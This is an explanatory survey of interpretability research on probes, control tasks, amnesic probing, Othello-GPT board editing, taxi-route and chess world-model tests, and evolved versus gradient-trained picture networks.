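A probe can predict a correct answer that the model never gives, but the model may not be using the information the probe found. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, or it may have picked up a by-product that later layers don't use. Researchers use control tasks to check whether the probe learned the task itself, and interventions to check whether later layers depend on the information.

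### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe for parts of speech could succeed by recognising each word and recalling its usual tag. The network would then have supplied only the word's identity, which was already in the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. For the sentences "They run. The run ended." the labels might be:

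| | They | run | The | run | ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real task | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun | verb |
| Control task | verb | adjective | noun | adjective | noun |

The word "run" has the same control tag in every sentence, so a probe can predict the tag in new text, but only by memorising which tag goes with the word. The network can't have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up after it was trained. Shuffling the tags separately for each occurrence of a word would be a different test, because no probe could then predict them in new sentences.

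Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on the real tags are therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

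Pimentel and colleagues object that random tags make an unnatural task, which the best possible probe would solve purely by memorising. A high control score shows that a probe can memorise words, but not that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe. A probe that needs a lot of memorised detail requires more bits.

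Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

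### Removing a property from the activations

A selective probe can still decode a property that the network does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from BERT's final activations and checking whether BERT still predicted words correctly.

They first fitted a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads the direction *w*, scaled to length 1, they replaced each activation *h* with

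$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

With *w* = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the probe now gives the same output for every activation. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers fitted a new probe, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was 94%.

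| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

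The start of a phrase is easy to decode from BERT's hidden states, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's last step probably depends on that information. Removing grammatical relations did only slightly more damage than removing 738 random directions, so that result is weak evidence either way. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

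In this test, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's training, word accuracy was 57.7%. It fell to 56.9% when they removed information about phrase starts and 56.2% when they removed information about phrase ends, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% when they removed random directions instead. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries to predict hidden words. It may also have used them in earlier layers, but removing the information from the final activations can't show that.

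### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Deleting a property from a network's hidden states can show that the network relies on it, but the prediction being tested is vague: the output should get worse. A more demanding test is to change the property to a particular new value and predict exactly how the output should change. The best-known example uses Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022).

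In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A list of moves shows where each disc was placed, but a reader has to work through all the later flips to know its current colour.

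Othello-GPT has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "A4", without any board or rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorised games, the researchers also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version's error rate was 0.02%.

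They then fitted a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time. The researchers concluded that the network stores the board in a non-linear format.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the non-linear probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The control with random weights is evidence against this, because the same kind of probe was wrong more than 25% of the time there. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a random network may also make the moves harder to read.

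### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%.

Suppose the activation has an entry *m* that is +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another entry, *t*, is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

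| Player to move | *t* | Disc belongs to | *m* | Colour | *m* × *t* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +1 | player to move | +1 | black | +1 |
| Black | +1 | opponent | −1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | player to move | +1 | white | −1 |
| White | −1 | opponent | −1 | black | +1 |

A linear probe can read ownership directly from *m*. Colour is the product of *m* and *t*, which no weighted sum can compute, just as a linear probe couldn't read the XOR of two bits. A probe with a hidden layer can multiply them and probably did, so the worry about non-linear probes was partly right. But the network had already done the hard part, which was tracking the flips.

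The rules are the same for both players, so a network doesn't need to represent which one is Black. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. They use the case to warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the new labels work even for a single-layer Othello-GPT.

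A predictor can reach some of this accuracy without tracking flips. Garg built one that uses who placed each disc and when, but ignores flips, and it classified 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for colours scored 74% in the same experiment, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks the board. The linear probe for ownership scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the predictor's score and a perfect one.

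### Flipping a disc inside the network

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They gave the network a partial game and chose one square to change, for example E6 from white to black.
2. At a middle layer, they adjusted the hidden activation at the last move until the probe reported the altered board.
3. They let the network compute the next layer, made the same change there, and continued to the last layer.
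4. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

If the altered board has four legal moves, the researchers take the network's four highest-scoring moves. If three of these are legal, the score is 2 errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. For comparison, they also score the unedited network's predictions against the altered board.

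| Edit | Average errors with the edit | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues: change a disc's colour, boards reachable in legal play | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Li and colleagues: the same, unreachable boards | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

Since each wrong move counts twice, 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 boards. The unreachable boards are an especially good test because no list of legal moves in the training data could have led to them.

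Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit than Li and colleagues. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a constant, to the residual stream at every layer. The direction for a square is the same in every game, but which moves become legal depends on the surrounding discs. Adding the same values to the logits each time couldn't produce the right changes on 1,000 different boards, so later layers must combine the edited square with the rest of the board. Li and colleagues' edits also worked poorly when they changed only the deepest layers, and they attribute this to the network having too few layers left to adapt its predictions.

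### One board, many local rules

The Othello result has held up in other networks, although the replications test different parts of it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 3–6%.

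Yuan and Søgaard then aligned the final activations of pairs of models with a linear map and found cosine similarities of 0.69–0.97. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, because the models had trained on only 20,000 games and 27–38% of the next moves they predicted in random games were illegal. Similar activations could also arise because the models predict similar moves, and the study included no interventions on the activations.

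Work on individual neurons shows more clearly how the network computes and uses the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, build on a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues, which described the network as a bag of heuristics. One neuron from the 2024 analysis follows a rule for a single row: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The network seems to have learned many special cases like this instead of the single flipping rule a person would apply everywhere.

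Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To test a rule, they chose two patterns of discs that each make the same move legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons for one pattern. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern and in 8% of positions with the other.

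The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in about two-thirds of the matching positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the researchers conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models combine sophisticated mechanisms with simple heuristics. Othello-GPT fits this description because it keeps a usable record of the whole board but appears to update and read it with many local rules.

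Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves rises to about 7% near the end of a game. They could also decode from its activations whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. They left for future work the question of whether changing those activations would make the network break a particular rule, so the result so far shows only that this information can be decoded.

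### What an intervention leaves open

An edited activation may be unlike anything the network produces in a real game. The researcher chooses the strength of the edit, and a strong edit could trigger computation that the network doesn't use in ordinary predictions. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trained networks on several versions of the rules, notes that editing every layer has the strongest effect but may be excessive. For boards reachable in legal play, researchers could test an edit by copying in the activation from a real game that reached the altered board and checking whether the network predicts the same moves as it does after the artificial edit.

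A successful edit also doesn't prove that the probe found the exact direction the network uses. In *MetaOthello*, a probe for one version of the game could edit the board in another version nearly as well as the correct probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. An edit can also change other properties. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the removed labels back to BERT and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information too.

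Failed edits are just as hard to interpret, because the network may have another copy of the information. Suppose two entries both hold the value 5 and the next layer uses whichever is larger. Setting one of them to 0 doesn't change the result, even though the network was using the value. In a similar example from Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at one layer, but the probe decoded its original colour again at the next. The edit changed only the activation at the last move, so attention could still draw on information about the original board from earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, and suggest that the network may partly repair its own computation. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues conclude that a world model may be readable from one layer but require edits at several to control.

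Singh and colleagues tested directly for a second copy of the decoded information by removing the probe's directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and training a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three options, compared with 99.4% before the removal. This rules out a second linear copy at that point, but not a non-linear copy or one at another layer or token position.

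Even a clean edit doesn't show how much the network normally relies on the property. From about the middle of an Othello game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete correct board. When few empty squares are left and most are legal moves, a simpler method may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network probably has at least two ways to find legal moves late in the game, and the edit shows only that the board representation can change the result.

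## Can decoding succeed when behaviour is incoherent?

In Othello-GPT, the decoded board and the predicted moves mostly agree. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a case where decoding succeeded but behaviour was incoherent. They trained transformers on taxi directions through Manhattan. A probe could usually identify the taxi's current intersection, and the next turn was almost always legal, but a street map rebuilt from the networks' routes contained many impossible streets.

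### Taxi directions through Manhattan

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "N NW E". The networks received no map or coordinates.

The researchers trained separate networks on each of three training sets. The first contained the shortest route for each of 2.9 million real taxi journeys, the second 31 million routes that would be shortest if random traffic slowed some streets, and the third 91 million random walks. They then fitted a linear probe to each network's last layer to predict the current intersection.

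| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random weights) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | ≈ 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | ≈ 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | ≈ 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. So all three networks look excellent on the usual tests. The last three columns measure whether their predictions are consistent with one another over longer stretches.

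### Why legal next moves prove little

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a column-filling game. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. Suppose a model always gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the earlier moves were. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full on (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of possible boards. On those boards, any move the model makes is legal, even though it stores nothing about the board.

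This model's errors appear in longer continuations. If column 1 has room for two more discs on board A and ten on board B, playing column 1 three times in a row is legal only on B. The model accepts that continuation on both boards, so it has failed to distinguish them.

The distinction scores measure this kind of failure. For the taxi networks, a state is the current intersection plus the destination, and a network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 0.01. The researchers take routes to two different states and list the shortest continuations that are legal from the first state but not from the second. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first route but not after the second. Precision is the share of continuations accepted only after the first route that are legal only from the first state.

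The compression test checks for the opposite mistake. The researchers take two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. They sample 30 continuations after one route and check whether the network accepts them all after the other. If it rejects even one turn, the pair fails. The model that ignores the board would get a perfect compression score because it treats all boards alike, so a network has to do well on both tests.

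The network trained on random walks distinguished states almost perfectly but failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers checked only one turn ahead, its compression score was 100%.

### A street map rebuilt from routes

To picture the problem, the researchers generated 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections and tried to draw a map on which the routes would be possible. They kept every intersection in its true position and added streets like this:

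1. Follow a route turn by turn. If Manhattan has a street in the stated direction, draw it and move along it.
2. If it doesn't, try every intersection within half a mile and find the one from which the most of the following turns would work.
3. Draw a new street to that intersection and label it with the direction the network gave.

Suppose the network outputs "NW" where no street runs north-west, and the turns that follow fit best from an intersection to the east. The algorithm then draws a street labelled north-west that runs east. The rebuilt map had many streets like this, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

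A network with a perfect map might still make occasional mistakes, so the researchers ran a control. They took correct routes and changed one random turn in about 20% of them, to match the share of routes the network had got wrong. The map rebuilt from these routes was much closer to the real one, so isolated random errors don't explain the result. But the control doesn't cover errors from a network that has a correct map and sometimes confuses one intersection with another. Its turns would suit the wrong intersection, so its errors would look systematic.

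The random pairs were also harder than the journeys in the usual test, where about 99% of this network's routes were valid. When pairs were drawn the same way as in training, more than 95% of routes were valid, but the rebuilt maps still had impossible streets.

### Detours and other tasks

The researchers then forced the networks off their chosen routes. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, always leaving the destination within reach. These are the shares of routes that were still valid:

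| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The last figure fell from 74% to 51% when each detour was the legal turn that the network ranked lowest instead of a random legal turn. The first two networks were trained on routes without detours, so it isn't surprising that they did poorly. But a network that tracked its position on a correct map could have carried on from wherever the detour left it.

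The same tests distinguished two Othello networks that had similar results on next-move tests and probes. The network used in the editing experiments, which was trained on random legal games, had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00. A network trained on games from championship tournaments scored 0.00 and 0.27. When random moves replaced 10% of each network's own moves, 97% of games were still legal for the network trained on random games, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games. Random games cover many situations that skilled players avoid, just as random walks cover many that sensible drivers avoid.

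The language model GPT-4 showed a similar gap. It solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it was consistent about which further clues were allowed in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, and these results depend on its replies to prompts, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### How can the probe be right?

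The activations may contain the location along with other information that affects the output. Suppose two routes to the same intersection produce the activations (5, 0) and (5, 2). A probe that reads only the first entry gives the same location for both. If the logit for turning north is the first entry minus twice the second, it is 5 after one route and 1 after the other, so the network's predictions differ even though the probe is correct.

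Alternatively, the network may have the right location when the probe reads it but lose it later. *World Modeling in Transformers* gives good evidence that this happens in the random-walk network. The researchers decoded the location at the end of both routes in 146 compression tests, and it was correct every time, including in the 94 tests that the network failed. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and moved the destination. When the destination was at most four moves away, 98% of pairs passed, but only 17% passed when it was more than 60 moves away, even though the location decoded at the end of both routes was still almost always correct.

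They also found that this network uses a good internal map. When they replaced the direction for the current intersection with the direction for another, the network's next turn was right for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. To test for streets, they inserted an intersection's direction, gave the network a turn, and checked which other intersection's signal grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of 8,934 streets.

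The network represents thousands of intersections in a small part of the residual stream, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, another intersection's signal can become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This is the kind of systematic error that the random-error control couldn't rule out. It happens mostly late in long journeys, when the destination is still far away. Such states made up 0.1% of states in ordinary routes and 5.4% in the harder routes used to rebuild the map, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

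When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every turn, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with the hardest detours rose from 63% to 72%. A weak location signal therefore explains only part of the failure. The rebuilt map is poor evidence that this network has an incoherent internal map, but it correctly showed that something goes wrong on long routes.

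This defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. *World Modeling in Transformers* reports that only 13% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy from one of these networks and 17% from the other, compared with 99.6% from the random-walk network. The original probes were 91% and 92% accurate on the same two networks. The choice of decoder probably explains some of the difference. The later study used a simpler decoder, which compares each activation with the average for every intersection, and a fitted probe can ignore variation that would mislead such a comparison.

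#### Was the network undertrained?

Vafa and colleagues trained on the random walks for only one pass. Teoh and colleagues used six, because performance was still improving after the first. Ordinary next-token training then reached a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns. Some of the original incoherence therefore seems to come from unfinished training. When Teoh and colleagues also trained the network to predict its next hidden activation, the compression score rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%.

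Their results also show that compression doesn't reliably predict how well a network handles detours. A network trained with one of the other methods scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87% of its routes survived the detours, slightly more than with ordinary training. Training the network to predict several future tokens at once left compression almost unchanged (0.64) but raised the detour score to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), however, reports that predicting several tokens improves compression on the shortest-route data.

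### How much depends on the cut-off?

The compression test is very strict. Suppose each of the 30 continuations has 60 turns, which makes 1,800 turns in total. If each turn independently had a 0.05% chance of being rejected, only 41% of pairs would pass. The cut-off of 0.01 matters too, because a turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other counts as a disagreement. In a smaller sample, Vafa and colleagues tried other cut-offs on the random-walk network:

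| Cut-off | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

As they point out, no cut-off gives perfect scores on all three measures, but at a cut-off of 0.0001 the network looks much more coherent than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

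For some training sets, even an ideal predictor could fail the compression test. In the routes with traffic, the streets a driver has already avoided are evidence about where the traffic is, so two routes to the same intersection should lead to different predictions. Similarly, the order of moves in a tournament game may be evidence about the players. In the random walks, two routes of equal length provide no such evidence, so that network's score is the easiest to interpret.

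#### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cut-off by looking only at a network's top choice. They trained 24 small transformers on chess games and had an opponent play against each one. The opponent always picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The opponent succeeds if the network's top choice is ever illegal.

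All 24 networks made some illegal moves. The one trained on the usual next-token objective with 10 million random games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of 1,000 games. Another opponent followed the Manhattan study's hardest detours by always playing the legal move the network ranked lowest. It forced an illegal move in only 52% of games, fewer than an opponent that moved at random (67%).

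A network trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, as the strongest opponent succeeded just under 40% of the time. But that success rate rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves. The network had apparently learned the rules well only for positions that people tend to reach.

A forced illegal move proves that the network made an error, however acceptance is defined. But the test checks only whether the top move is legal, so a network that had learned a single legal move for each position would pass even if it rejected every other legal move.

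The chess networks are another example of decoding that succeeds where behaviour fails. Balogh and Jelasity tested an opponent that tries to make the board decoded from the last layer as wrong as possible. When this opponent forced the random-game network into an illegal move, the decoded board still showed in 86% of cases that the move was illegal. They also found that the changes to the activation that would improve the decoded board were almost perpendicular to those that would improve the next move. They conclude that most of their networks make little use of the decoded board.

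The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because most pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The probe also read only the last layer, so the network might have used a board representation in an earlier layer. Editing the board representation at earlier layers, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, would be a better test.

### What do networks learn from a few new examples?

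All these tests measure a network's behaviour on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned networks on small new tasks to see how they would generalise. They call their method an inductive-bias probe, although it doesn't read hidden activations.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that organises games by their boards should make the same prediction for different move orders that reach the same board, and should often make different predictions for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for separating different boards. A transformer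 with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello gave no advantage on this test.

The trained network separated boards with different legal moves better (0.63) than boards with the same legal moves (0.46). In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network of a different design to output the whole board. Even when the board it produced was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. They conclude that the networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves.

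This is consistent with the successful probes and edits on Othello-GPT. A network can encode the whole board and still generalise from 100 examples mainly according to which moves are legal, if legal moves are more prominent in its activations. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% without the Othello training, so it had learned something useful about the board beyond which moves were legal. Similarly, in the random-walk taxi network, the hidden states for intersections with the same legal turns point in similar directions, but a decoder can still tell the intersections apart.

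#### Planets without gravity

The researchers' best-known example is about planets. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network to output this force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't involve distance at all. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. The program then recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples.

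The control makes it unlikely that the small amount of data or the formula search produced the strange formulas. But the formulas shouldn't be taken as laws stored in the network, because a search program always returns some formula, and it will probably return a different one for each sample if the network's answers are inaccurate in a complicated way. The experiment does show that the network's answers didn't follow Newton's law.

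Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the training set-up caused this failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. A linear readout of the coordinates from its token embeddings had an R² of only 0.86, which they consider too inaccurate for calculating distances. They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors.

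The result depended on how many past positions the network could see. With 100, linear probes decoded the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two, the force rose to 0.999 and the ellipse fell to about 0.9. A short calculation shows why. If *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the position at step *t*, *a* is the acceleration and Δ*t* is the time between steps, then

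$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

A network that sees only two positions can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, so it mainly has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate long-range predictions, so it was a sensible solution to the network's training task.

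The reply shows that a transformer can learn to represent forces, but it doesn't show that the network would apply them to a new task. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and studied a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. To answer the original result directly, someone would have to fine-tune the two-position network on a few known forces and check whether its other answers follow Newton's law.

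## Can networks with the same outputs work differently inside?

The taxi networks looked coherent until researchers tested longer routes. Two networks can also give the same output for every input tested and still compute it in different ways. The clearest examples come from tasks small enough for researchers to check every input.

### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns a colour. Running it on all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 grid produces the picture, which is a complete map of the network's outputs on that grid. Plotting one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel gives another picture, so a researcher can see each step of the computation without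 fitting a probe.

One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 images at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the software made small random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. One line of descent led to a skull without anyone having set a target. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting all the weights to reduce the error, to train a second network to reproduce the skull, and the two images look identical.

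For a fair comparison, the researchers first had to convert the evolved network, an irregular web whose connections skipped over layers. They sorted its neurons into layers and added extra neurons that copy a value forward wherever a connection skipped a layer. The converted network computes exactly the same picture. They then gave a copy of this architecture random weights and trained it. The evolved solution was therefore one of the settings that training could have reached. (Training on the original web got stuck in all three attempts.)

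In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the neuron images are irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing the two sides of one symmetrical face. They also call it entangled, since features that should vary independently affect each other. In a unified factored representation, each regularity has a single mechanism and independent features stay separate.

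A fractured network can produce the same output as a unified one. Suppose an image's brightness at horizontal position *x* should be |*x*|, the distance from the middle. A unified network computes |*x*| in one neuron and multiplies it by a weight of 1. A fractured network uses one neuron for the left half and another for the right half, each with its own weight of 1.

| | Brightness at *x* = −0.4 | Brightness at *x* = 0.4 |
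| --- | --- | --- |
| Either network | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unified network, weight raised to 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fractured network, right-hand weight raised to 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of test, called a weight sweep, on the real networks. They varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another produced a wink. In an evolved apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained skull produced meaningless distortions. In the trained apple, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

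### How much do the skulls prove?

Individual neurons may be the wrong thing to plot. In the fractured example above, neither neuron is symmetrical, but their sum is |*x*|, so a plot of the sum would be symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues therefore plotted the principal components of each layer of the trained skull network. These looked slightly more orderly than the neurons, but far less orderly than the evolved network. The researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of neurons, and the evolved network again produced much more meaningful variations.

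The sweeps are not fully independent of the neuron images, though. If every neuron image in a layer is symmetrical, any weighted sum of them is too, so no change to the later weights can break the symmetry. The sweeps that control one recognisable feature, such as the mouth, add more evidence, because symmetry alone doesn't guarantee them.

The researchers also judged order by eye. They chose which sweeps to print, aiming to show both networks at their best, and published the full set online. A numerical score, such as the difference between each neuron's image and its mirror image, would make the comparison less subjective. The researchers studied only three pictures in depth (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), but they found the same disorder when they trained networks with a more standard type of neuron.

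Training matched the two networks' outputs only at the pixels inside the frame, but both networks also accept coordinates outside it. Plotting their outputs there might reveal a difference in behaviour without examining the internals of either network.

#### Is gradient descent to blame?

Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces disorder. They cite earlier work in which evolving networks towards a fixed target picture produced more bloated networks than Picbreeder's users had found, so having a target may matter more than the method. Ordinary training can also produce representations that are factored in another sense. Shai and colleagues found separate subspaces in trained networks, but they didn't test whether single weights control single features.

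Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. In one version of their method, a second network compresses each neuron's image into two numbers and rebuilds it, and the training penalizes the main network for images that the second network rebuilds badly. With this penalty, gradient descent produced a network that draws a nearly identical butterfly but has more regular neuron images.

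The penalty rewards regular images, so regular images are weak evidence of a better representation. A test on arithmetic is more informative. Transformers learning division modulo 97 usually memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones. The fastest version of the method reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps, comparing the medians of eight runs. The step count excludes the work of training the second network.

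#### From skulls to language models

The disorder doesn't affect the skull image while the weights stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues argue that it matters when a network has to generalise, create something new or continue learning. The weight sweeps make this plausible but don't test it directly, because training changes many weights at once, in a direction that reduces the error.

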